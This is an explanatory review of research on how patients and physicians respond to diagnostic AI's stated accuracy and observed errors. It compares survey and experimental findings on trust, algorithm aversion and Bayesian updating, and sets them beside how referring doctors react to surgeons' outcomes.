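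That may not be the higher standard it appears to be, because someone who already assumes that AI is as accurate as doctors has no reason to trust it more on learning that it is. However, the men gave AI in healthcare a median trust rating of 6 out of 10, against 8 for urologists, so many of them probably did not start from that assumption. They were readers of a newsletter for prostate cancer patients, and only about 5.5% of its subscribers responded, so the percentages may not hold for other patients.

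### A doctor's word that the AI is more accurate

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 US adults in early 2021 to choose between a physician and an AI for a diagnosis. Participants imagined that their family doctor suspected either leukaemia or sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. They could see Dr. Williams, a specialist, or go to the Med-X clinic, where a nurse would take samples and an AI would do all the analysis. Insurance would cover only one.

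A random half of participants also read that their doctor said studies in leading journals had proven the AI more accurate than specialists. This raised the odds of choosing the AI, meaning the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't, by 48% (95% interval 24% to 77%). After weighting to match the US population, 47.1% of all participants chose the AI. With that average, a 48% rise in the odds means the share choosing the AI rose from roughly 42% to 52%, so nearly half of those who read that the AI was more accurate still chose Dr. Williams.

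Other changes to the story raised the odds about half as much as proof of greater accuracy did. The odds rose by 27% if a trained counsellor at the AI clinic would interview the patient for 45 minutes, and by 25% if the doctor recommended the clinic to all patients and a nurse had already found an appointment. Together, these two changes would raise the odds by about 59%, slightly more than proof of accuracy did, even though a convenient appointment doesn't make a diagnosis more likely to be right, as a long interview might.

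The severity of the illness had no detectable effect on how often people chose AI overall, although an error about leukaemia could be fatal and the researchers described sleep apnoea mainly as a nuisance. If people cared only about accuracy, the accuracy claim should have had a larger effect in the leukaemia story, but the published analysis doesn't show whether it did.

Before the survey, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona, using an early version of the leukaemia story. The patients could have paid $1,000 to see both the AI and the cancer specialist, but most wanted to see only the specialist, even though the interviewer had told them the AI was more accurate.

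### Choosing between visits that all use AI

Bracic and colleagues asked a different question in their rash survey, because AI made the initial diagnosis in every visit they described. Participants imagined a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, which a booth would photograph for the AI. From December 2024 to January 2025, 3,000 participants each judged six pairs of visits, which produced 36,000 ratings.

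The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits. They could then calculate how much each feature changed the chance that people would pick a visit, averaged over all the other features:

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
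| AI about as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |
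| AI trained on mostly white, male and wealthy people | No information about data | No detectable change |

Performance had the largest effect on participants' choices, and they mentioned it most often when explaining their first choice (26%, against 23% for a clinician's presence). Nearly three fifths of the gain came from improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to about as good as one. Improving it further to "better than a specialist" added 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did.

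If the effects add up, participants would slightly prefer a clinician with an AI as good as a general practitioner (19.1 + 18.4 = 37.5) to an AI that beats specialists but works without a clinician (32.5). That could be sensible, because a clinician can feel the rash, ask whether anyone else at home is itching and notice if the AI makes an obvious mistake. But a clinician who usually accepts the AI's answer would add little accuracy, and the description left out what the clinician would do.

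The result for biased training data is harder to interpret. Participants weren't put off by learning that a system was trained mostly on white patients, although such a system may do worse on darker skin. They may have assumed that an AI with undisclosed data had the same bias, and so learned nothing new from the disclosure. Their preference for representative data fits this explanation, because it shows that they didn't assume undisclosed data were representative. But some may not have understood why the training data mattered, and others may have expected the system to work well for people like themselves, since about 62% of participants were white.

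### Labels for a heart-rhythm app

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, gave 340 US patients something closer to a track record. The patients imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. They compared 16 pairs of labels for the app. Each label gave the app's sensitivity and specificity, and the figures were either high or low. The labels also varied in seven other ways:

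| Change to the label | Effect on which app patients would trust more (points) | Effect on which app they would use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High instead of low performance | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Mentions a healthcare provider's oversight | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Explains what the AI adds to usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Shares data only if the patient opts in | +9.0 | +10.9 |
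| Mentions endorsement by experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The effects in the last row could be due to chance. Regulatory approval ranked first for trust but fourth for use, where provider oversight ranked first. Patients with better health literacy or numeracy responded more to the performance figures. Provider oversight raised the chance of choosing an app by 30 percentage points among people aged 55 or over and by 13 to 14 points among younger adults.

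In a second experiment, the same patients rated four labels one at a time. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is more realistic, because patients usually consider one device rather than a pair. High performance still increased trust in the results and willingness to use the app. In 71% of the ratings, patients agreed that they would trust the app's results, but in 63% they said they would seek a second opinion. They were less likely to want one if the label mentioned approval or oversight. High performance may have had a similar effect, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

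### Whether the response is the right size

In all these studies except Juravle's, people relied more on a source with a better record, as they should, but the results don't show that they adjusted by the right amount. Robertson's participants learned only that the AI was "more accurate", which could mean 91% against 90% or 95% against 70%. Bracic's participants learned whether the AI was better or worse than a specialist, but not by how much. Without the size of the difference, nobody can calculate how much it should have changed participants' choices.

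In Robertson's experiment, anyone who fully believed the claim that the AI was more accurate, and cared only about accuracy, would have chosen the AI however small its lead. Only about 52% of those who heard the claim did, so many participants must have doubted it, cared about something else or paid it little attention.

People probably give too little weight to other parts of a record, such as external validation. It changed trust in the heart app only a sixth as much as performance did, and less than a third as much as the rules on sharing data did. Yet an external test can overturn a performance figure, as one did for Epic's sepsis model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that participants took phrases such as "tested and evaluated" as a sign that basic checks were in place, and relied on the doctor's recommendation for the rest. This shortcut is understandable, but it works only if the doctor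 has looked at how the developer tested the app.

Bracic's participants similarly gave the local hospital's certification less weight than approval by the FDA or the Mayo Clinic. Testing a system at the local hospital is the best way to find out whether it works on that hospital's patients and equipment. Bracic and colleagues also say this, but add that hospitals differ in their resources for such tests. A patient could therefore reasonably trust the Mayo Clinic more than a small hospital with no AI specialists.

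Participants in the heart app experiment may have given regulatory approval too much weight. Approval raised trust about as much as high performance did, although the labels already listed the accuracy figures. Approval can give patients a reason to believe those figures, but only if the regulator has checked them. With real devices, patients often can't tell whether it has, because most of the FDA's public summaries leave out sensitivity.

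Researchers could directly measure how strongly people respond to track records by giving them numbers. They might tell one group that an AI catches 90% of melanomas and a dermatologist 88%, then raise the AI's figure to 92%, 94% and so on for other groups, with specificity held equal. The gap at which half the participants choose the AI would show how much accuracy a typical person gives up to have a human. Researchers would also need to ask participants how far they believed the figures.

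### Why someone might choose the less accurate doctor

**Doubt about the claim.** Suppose Ruth's dermatologist is right 90% of the time, and a clinic tells her that its AI is right 95% of the time. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the clinic's figure is correct and a 40% chance that the AI is right only 80% of the time. Her expected accuracy for the AI is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80%, or 89%, so she should choose the dermatologist. She should choose the AI only if she is more than two thirds sure of the clinic's figure. If a regulator's approval raised her confidence to 80%, even without providing new figures, the AI's expected accuracy would be 92% and she should choose it.

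Robertson's results suggest that doubt of this kind is common. Participants rated their trust in AI companies on a scale from −5 to 5, and each extra point was associated with 29% higher odds of choosing the AI. A difference of about one and a half points was therefore associated with as large an increase in the odds as the claim of proven accuracy. Trust was not randomly assigned, so other differences between people could explain part of the link.

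**Personal circumstances.** Longoni and colleagues found that patients worry an AI will ignore what is unusual about them. This worry is reasonable when a patient can name something that makes the record a poor guide, such as hair across a mole. It is less reasonable when the patient just has a general feeling of being different. The people the AI was tested on were all unusual in some way too, and if it had often gone wrong by ignoring their peculiarities, those errors would be in its record.

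Patients may worry about being heard as well as about accuracy. In Robertson's experiment, a promise that the AI would use 36 measurements to tailor its advice had no clear effect (11% higher odds, which could be due to chance), but the interview with a counsellor did. The same concern can count against doctors. In a 2021 study by Frank and colleagues, cited by Bracic and colleagues, people were more likely to prefer an AI's diagnosis if they believed that clinicians would ignore what was unique about them.

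A patient might accept slightly lower accuracy in return for a doctor who will answer for mistakes. This could explain why participants preferred to have a clinician present, but they could equally have expected the clinician to catch errors, or wanted company.

In Robertson's study, the family doctor's promise to explain the results and use them in forming an overall opinion applied to both the AI and the specialist. It gave neither option an obvious advantage, so its failure to make people more willing to choose the AI is little evidence against this motive. An experiment could separate the motives better by varying who would be legally responsible for a mistake while keeping the stated accuracy the same.

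If Ruth picks the dermatologist because she doubts the AI's record, better evidence should change her mind. But it may not if she wants somebody to be accountable, and that isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiments mostly record what people chose, so they don't distinguish these two cases.

### What people say about AI diagnosis in surveys

Attitude surveys usually ask how people feel about AI without telling them how accurate it is. In a November 2026 Gallup survey, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 percentage points below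 the share of patients who were open to them.

The title of Thompson (2026), *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, compares patients' comfort with doctors' own comfort, rather than with how comfortable doctors expect patients to be. These are separate claims, because a doctor can be uneasy about AI and still judge patients' feelings correctly.

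Other surveys from the same autumn found much less enthusiasm. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents to the Pew Research Center's survey would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. Pasquini adds that 47% expected AI to worsen relations between patients and doctors, and 10% expected it to improve them. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026) report in *Your doctor may already be using AI* that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI.

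The wording probably explains much of the difference. Gallup told respondents that a clinician could overrule the AI, whereas a doctor who "relies on" AI might sound like one who has stopped thinking. Outside the United States, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. These patients were generally favourable to AI but preferred explainable systems and physician-led decisions.

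In both the surveys and the experiments, people want a clinician involved. The experiments also show, as the surveys couldn't, that information about performance can matter as much as a clinician's involvement, or more. Bracic's results suggest that patients who want human oversight also care about accuracy figures, at least when they can see the figures and compare them easily.

### Imagined choices and real ones

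Hypothetical choices may exaggerate the effect of a record. Bracic's participants saw a short list of features that stated performance explicitly, and they had little else to consider. Real patients may be frightened or in pain, and their doctor may have already recommended something. Robertson and colleagues suspect that a family doctor would influence real patients even more than hypothetical ones.

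In Schneider and Epstein's survey of bypass patients in Pennsylvania, most said they would change surgeons if theirs had a high death rate. But of those who had known about the published ratings before their operations, only about one in five said the ratings had much effect on their choice. The comparison is rough, since some of them may have found that their surgeon had a good rating and had no reason to change.

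Patients' weak response to records in practice may not be limited to AI. In Longoni's experiments, people readily picked the more accurate of two doctors when the researchers showed them the accuracy figures side by side. Few patients choose a doctor that way, because they seldom have the figures.

Patients may not get a choice about AI. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that nearly half of US adults don't know whether AI has played a part in their care. Just over half feel they have little or no control over its use, according to *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026). The experiments assume that patients know about the AI, know its record and can refuse it.

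People can choose to consult a chatbot at home, and many do so without waiting for a record of its performance. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that a quarter of US adults have used AI for health information or advice. More than half of recent users did so before or after seeing a doctor. Getting information this way is a smaller step than letting a Med-X clinic make the diagnosis. The prostate cancer patients surveyed by Chai and colleagues made a similar distinction. Fewer than 5% would reject an AI's treatment recommendation outright, but none would accept it without checking further, usually with their doctor.

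## How trust changes as people see successes and errors

Suppose Ruth tries a skin app on another mole, one that a surgeon is about to remove anyway. The app classifies it as harmless, but the pathologist finds an early melanoma. Until then, Ruth knew only the app's stated accuracy. Now she has to decide how much this one error should change her trust in it.

Most research on how trust changes after successes and errors uses tasks outside medicine, such as checking grammar or guessing people's ages, because participants can find out within seconds whether an answer was right, while a missed melanoma may not be discovered for years.

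### Comparing an update with the Bayesian step

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people how likely an AI is to be right, show them whether its next answer was right, and ask again. The difference between the two estimates is the update. Researchers judge its size by comparing it with the Bayesian step, the change that the updating formula would produce.

How much a single success or error should change someone's trust depends on how much weight their initial belief carries. If Ruth expects the app to be right 80% of the time, one error should lower her estimate to 72.7% if her belief carries the weight of ten observed cases, but only to 79.2% if it carries the weight of a hundred.

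Researchers can't observe how many cases a belief is worth. So in their experiment on carrying beliefs from one task to the next, Biswas and colleagues asked participants to predict, before each task, what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct and if it were wrong. For a belief worth n cases, the two predictions should differ by 1/(n + 1). If Ruth says 82% and 73%, the difference is 9 points, so her belief is worth about ten cases.

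The researchers then fit a straight line to everyone's actual changes against the Bayesian steps. Its slope measures how strongly people react to what they see. With Ruth's 80% belief worth ten cases, different slopes would mean:

| Slope | Change after an error (points) | Change after a success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (underreaction) | −3.6 | +0.9 |
| 1 (the Bayesian step) | −7.3 | +1.8 |
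| 1.5 (overreaction) | −10.9 | +2.7 |

In every row, an error changes Ruth's trust four times as much as a success does, because she expected a success. So people who react more strongly to an AI's failures than to its successes aren't necessarily being unfair to it.

### Early experiments on seeing an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied whether people would bet on a statistical model after watching it work. The term means preferring a human to an algorithm despite evidence that the algorithm performs at least as well.

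None of their five studies was medical. In three of them, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

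People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The 741 participants who saw both forecasters were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing the human's mistakes, which were generally larger than the model's, didn't significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had introduced it as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, but in the first study its forecasts were close enough to earn a bonus only about 18% of the time. Participants were still wrong to prefer human forecasts, which were close enough about 14% of the time, but that difference is hard to spot in 15 forecasts. In two other studies, participants forecast how US states ranked for airline passengers, and the humans' average error was almost twice the model's.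 Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, so the difficulty of comparing the two can't be the whole explanation.

Participants may have favoured the human forecasts partly because those forecasts were their own. They bet on the model more often when the alternative was another person's forecasts, although this compares separate experiments. A patient choosing between an app and a dermatologist isn't comparing the app with her own judgement, so her aversion to the algorithm might be weaker.

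Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people combine a model's stated accuracy with the accuracy they observe. Participants predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers told some of the 1,994 people in the first experiment that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large data set, and gave others no figure. After 20 predictions, they showed everyone that the model had got 80% of them right.

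Before that screen, people who had read a high accuracy figure switched from their own answers to the model's more often. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the screen, but only 1.4% afterwards.

Participants may have given those 20 cases too much weight. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right out of 20 about one time in eight, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against the 90% measured in a large test. But they had reason to doubt whether the earlier test applied to these speed daters.

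In a second experiment, the model got only 55% right, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference in trust between people told it was 60% accurate and people told it was 90% accurate. Discarding the stated figure made sense here, because a model that is right 90% of the time would do that badly in only about one in 17,000 such tests. A third experiment confirmed that observed accuracy affected trust whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, though the stated figure still had some effect.

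Yin and colleagues also looked at how individuals' trust in the model changed. The results were consistent with people comparing the model's score with their own and trusting it more if it did better, unless it fell far short of its stated accuracy. For Ruth, the relevant comparison is between the model and her dermatologist, but she rarely sees the dermatologist's score.

Observed accuracy also affected trust more than explanations did in an experiment on spotting offensive tweets. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared people's trust in classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, with or without highlighted words as an explanation. Trust rose with accuracy. Faithful explanations didn't persuade people to trust a bad classifier, and any explanation lowered trust in the best one.

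### Half-size updates and beliefs that don't move

In a 2026 experiment, Biswas and colleagues used the Bayesian comparison directly. Their simulated AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. Participants did ten rounds of each task. In every round, they chose whether to let the AI answer for them, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

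People's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula implies (slope 0.52, 95% interval roughly 0.40 to 0.64). If someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, gives that belief the weight of ten cases, and then sees the AI get 3 of 10 grammar questions right, the formula gives a new estimate of 55%. Someone with a slope of 0.5 would still expect about 67%, more than twice the AI's true accuracy.

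The benchmark comes from people's predictions about themselves, so the slope partly measures whether they reacted as strongly as they had said they would. Those predictions were often unusable, and the strictest analysis kept only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds, although looser rules gave similar slopes of 0.47 to 0.49. Errors in the predictions would tend to lower the slope even if people updated correctly, so the true slope may be somewhat higher than 0.52.

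The odds that people let the AI answer were about 21% higher when their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in themselves was 10 points higher.

An average of half a step could mean that everyone takes half steps, or that people take full steps about half the time. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data to find out which. People's estimates didn't change in 67.3% of rounds. The slope was 0.494 overall but 0.949 among the estimates that did change (95% interval 0.83 to 1.08).

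Participants usually left their estimate unchanged, and when they did change it, they moved it by about the Bayesian amount rather than half of it. They were more likely to change it when the AI's result surprised them, which helps explain why the overall slope is about a half even though only a third of estimates changed.

The 0.949 excludes every case in which people should have changed their answer and didn't, so it doesn't show that they are nearly perfect Bayesians when they pay attention. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. Someone who thinks in steps of ten points may feel slightly less sure after an error and still answer 80, and after thirty rounds some people may just be tired of the question.

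Biswas and colleagues compared participants who never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy during a task with those who changed it at least once. Both groups saw equally surprising results, and both began with estimates about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy. By the end, those who had changed their estimate were off by 21 points on average, and those who hadn't were still off by 30.

### How accuracy information affects following a recommendation

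A patient may believe that an AI is usually right and still not know what to do with its answer about her own mole. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people use an AI's answer in a particular case (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information). The task was again not medical. 377 US residents estimated the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. They then saw an AI's answer, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate.

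The researchers told about half of the participants nothing about the AI. They told the others that it was right about 76% of the time, and reminded them in every round that it recognised 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

This information made almost no difference to how people updated their estimates. Across both groups, 78.6% of estimates stayed the same after the recommendation. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. By that measure, participants were right 61.8% of the time before they saw the AI's recommendation and 66.2% of the time afterwards. They would have been right 76.3% of the time if they had copied the AI's recommendations.

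This result may be consistent with Yin's finding that stated accuracy affects trust. Participants in Kovach's study who got no figure guessed on average that the AI was right 67% of the time, so 76% was only slightly better than they would have assumed. In Yin's first experiment, people who were told 60% or 70% behaved much like people who were given no figure, and only figures of 90% or more made a clear difference. Kovach's participants who were told the 76% figure may also not have fully absorbed it, because at the end they estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average.

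With the rates that the informed group received, Bayes' rule says how far people should have moved. If the AI says "over 21", the odds that the person is over 21 should rise by a factor of 83/30, or about 2.8:

| Estimate before the AI says "over 21" | Average change (points) | Change under Bayes' rule (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% (average 2.5%) | +29 | +4 |
| 40% to 50% | +8 | +24 |
| At least 90% | Less than 1 | About +3 |

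People revised their confidence much too little when they were unsure, which is when the AI could have helped most, and much more than Bayes' rule suggests when the AI contradicted a confident answer. The larger revision may have been sensible, because people who were right only 62% of the time should not have been 97.5% sure, and the AI's disagreement gave them a reason to reconsider. The Bayesian figures also assume that the AI's errors were unrelated to the participants' own.

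When the AI agreed with them, people mostly ignored it. After an "over 21" recommendation, on average they didn't update if their own estimate was already above 62%, although someone who starts at 70% should move to about 87% when an AI like this one agrees. Kovach and colleagues got the best overall fit from models in which people first check whether the recommendation is compatible with what they already think, and change their minds only if it isn't.

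Patients may do the same. If Ruth already thinks her mole is probably harmless, an all-clear may not change her estimate, and a warning may alarm her. She couldn't judge from either reaction how reliable the answer was.

### Physicians who see results that contradict an AI

Doctors might learn from results better than people recruited to judge photographs. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. The task concerned treatment, not diagnosis. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

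The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
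| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

By following the labels, the physicians produced evidence that seemed to support the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 patients in the first group recovered, compared with 14 in the second. The first group had more recoveries because more of its patients got the drug. Among patients who got it, 70% recovered in both groups.

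The first experiment is weaker evidence that physicians failed to learn than it appears. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily hide or create a 20-point difference in recovery rates. A physician who still suspected an 18-point difference hadn't seen enough patients to rule it out. Vinas and colleagues also didn't ask for a rating before the first patient, so nobody can calculate how much the physicians' ratings changed or how much they should have changed.

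The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because the typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, which is enough to show that a drug isn't raising recovery by 50 points. Yet they rated the drug about as highly as the one that worked. In both experiments, their rating for the "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. They may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how often untreated patients did.

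This doesn't show that physicians defer to AI in particular. Vinas and her co-authors had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a study that didn't attribute the labels to an AI. Physicians' opinions of AI also made no detectable difference to how they treated patients. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been tested, and many may have assumed it had. In practice, doctors would know much more about each patient than one label.

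People can learn from an AI's error only if they notice it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 Japanese physicians 20 written cases based on real patients. Each case came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in exactly half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. The researchers hoped this would help the physicians match their trust to the AI's reliability, a process called trust calibration.

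When the list contained the right diagnosis, these physicians said so 87% of the time, but they noticed only 36% of the time when it was missing. They accepted about three quarters of the lists, although only half contained the right diagnosis.

The question didn't improve the physicians' own diagnoses either. Those who were asked it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for those who weren't, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The physicians never learned which lists were wrong, so they had nothing to check their judgments against. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that asking people to assess an AI without an objective guide may make them overconfident in it.

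A doctor who misses two in three of an AI's errors will overestimate its accuracy, even if they adjust their opinion perfectly for each error they notice. A dermatologist who says that the clinic's software has never been wrong may therefore have missed some of its errors.

### Blame and regret after a misdiagnosis

Patients are more likely to hear about an error if it harms them. In two 2026 studies described by Cambridge Judge Business School, people held a hospital more responsible for a mistake that injured a patient, and were more inclined to take legal action, if the mistake involved AI than if it involved only a human doctor.

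The reaction was milder if the doctor had worked closely with the AI and combined its output with an independent assessment. It was stronger if the AI did the main work and the doctor only supervised, or if the doctor reviewed an answer the AI had already produced. The school's account gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear how large these differences were.

Samell and Spikseth (2025) compared misdiagnosis by an AI with misdiagnosis by a general practitioner in an experiment for their master's thesis, *No second chance for the machine*. Participants felt more regret when the AI was wrong. The thesis summary gives no figures, so this is weak evidence.

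More blame or regret after an error doesn't necessarily mean a larger drop in expected accuracy. A patient might blame a hospital for letting software decide alone and still think the software is usually right. She might also regret choosing the AI because it was the unusual choice, just as people regret an accident more if they took an unfamiliar route home. To measure a change in trust, researchers would have to ask patients how likely the AI or the doctor is to be right next time, both before and after each makes the same mistake.

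Distrust could also make an AI less accurate. In a separate study that the business school describes, people reported symptoms for a fictional emergency assessment. Those who thought they were writing to an AI gave poorer reports than those who thought they were writing to a doctor. If Ruth stops trusting a chatbot after one mistake and answers its questions carelessly, it will probably make more mistakes, and she will feel that her distrust was justified.

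### How referring doctors react to a surgeon's results

Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, studied how physicians changed their referrals after a patient they had sent to a surgeon did unusually well or badly. Referrals show how people respond to a human professional's successes and failures when real patients are at stake. The physicians who make them know more than patients do about how much luck an operation involves.

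The data covered US referrals from 2008 to 2012. According to *After a patient death, referring physicians shun female surgeons* in Becker's Hospital Review, an outcome was bad if the patient died within a week of surgery, and good if a patient from the riskiest 1% survived and stayed out of hospital for the next month.

AORN's *A New Kind of Gender Bias for Female Surgeons* reports that after a bad outcome, women surgeons lost 60% of their Medicare billings from the referring physician, while men lost 30%. After a good outcome, referrals to men rose more than referrals to women. Fierce Healthcare's *Women surgeons pay tougher consequences than male colleagues for bad health outcomes* adds that a bad experience with one woman surgeon made physicians less likely to start referring to other women.

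Physicians seem to have interpreted the same outcome differently depending on the surgeon's gender, attributing it to skill for one and luck for the other. A difference in prior beliefs can't easily explain this. If physicians were less certain about women surgeons because they had worked with fewer of them, good results should also have changed their opinions of women more. If they expected less of women, a woman's success should have surprised them more than a man's, and a patient's death less.

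Both drops look large for a single death. Suppose that one surgeon in five is poor, and that 4% of a poor surgeon's patients die, compared with 2% of a good surgeon's. One death raises the chance that the surgeon is poor from 20% to 33%, but it raises the expected death rate for the next patient only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Referrals can reasonably change by a much larger proportion than the death rate if an equally good surgeon works nearby. In an area with few surgeons, the same fall in referrals could send patients to someone worse.

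Haye, in *Effect of patient death on referrals to cardiac specialists*, also found that referrals to a heart surgeon fell after a patient died. The study compared each physician-surgeon pair with pairs that would have a patient die five quarters later, so a general decline in referrals is unlikely to explain the drop.

Each physician has only a short record of personal experience with a given specialist. McCarthy and Richards-Shubik (2026), in *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*, show that primary care physicians adjust their referrals based on their own patients' results. They estimate that with full information, about a quarter of patients would go to a different specialist, and results would improve by a small but meaningful amount. A physician who stops referring patients to a surgeon after one death may therefore be overreacting to that death while missing evidence from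 the patients of hundreds of other physicians.

### Why people may underreact and still abandon an AI after one error

The belief experiments found that people change their beliefs too little on average, whereas Dietvorst's participants turned away from a better model after seeing it err. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a small change in belief can reverse a choice. If Ruth thinks the app is right 85% of the time and her dermatologist 84%, an error that lowers her estimate for the app to 83% is enough to make her switch completely. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that after seeing the model perform, people were about as confident in its forecasts as in the human's, and most of those who were equally confident bet on the human. In the first study, confidence in the model had fallen by only about half a point on a five-point scale.

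**Strength of prior.** People should change firm beliefs slowly, but this doesn't explain why their updates were half the Bayesian size, because the Bayesian calculation already accounted for how firm they said their beliefs were. Prior beliefs could still explain why one error by a machine lowers trust so much. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that an app works and is right 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. After a single error, the chance that it is broken rises to 85%, and its expected accuracy falls from 94% to 57%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 90% chance that her dermatologist is right 90% of the time, and a 10% chance that the dermatologist is right only 70% of the time. The same error then lowers the dermatologist's expected accuracy from 88% to 85%.

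Both of these updates are consistent with Bayesian reasoning. If people believe that software either works or doesn't, it is rational for them to react sharply. But that belief doesn't fit diagnostic AI, which makes occasional mistakes even when it works as intended. Telling Ruth in advance to expect about one miss in every 17 melanomas should soften her reaction, and researchers could test whether it does.

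**Vividness.** In the reanalysis of the belief data, people were more likely to change their estimate after a surprising result and, when results were equally surprising, slightly more likely to change it after a failure than after a success. An app's routine successes might therefore go unnoticed, while a missed melanoma is impossible to ignore. This would explain both why trust changes too little on most days and why it changes a lot after a disaster. However, the estimates that did change moved by about the Bayesian amount, so that experiment gives no sign that people overreact once they notice something. A wrong answer about grammar is much easier to forget than a missed cancer, though. An experiment could settle this by keeping the AI's record the same and changing only how much harm its one error did.

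Dietvorst and his co-authors list the belief that machines do not learn among the explanations that earlier writers had proposed for distrust of algorithms, mostly from anecdotes. If a dermatologist will learn from a missed melanoma and an app won't, the miss is weaker evidence about the dermatologist's next diagnosis than about the app's. The reasoning is sound, but the premise isn't always true. A dermatologist may never hear about a miss, and a developer who does can correct it in every copy of the app at the next update. Ruth could ask the dermatologist and the developer what has changed since the mistake.

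A flaw in a diagnostic app recurs in every copy. If a flaw causes errors on 1% of moles, a dermatologist who sees 2,000 moles a year would make 20 errors, while an app that reads 200,000 would make 2,000. Hospitals and regulators therefore have good reason to treat an AI's mistake as more urgent than a physician's, and the public may be right to demand a fuller explanation for it. But the number of other people at risk doesn't change the chance that the app is wrong about a particular patient.

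When one system fails, people may also lose trust in systems that don't share its flaws. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In another experiment, harmful behaviour by one AI reduced people's trust in AI systems in general more than the same behaviour by one person reduced their trust in people. This resembles what happened to the women who lost referrals because of another woman's patient. A second app may share the first one's weakness, but Ruth would need some evidence of that before holding the first app's mistake against it.

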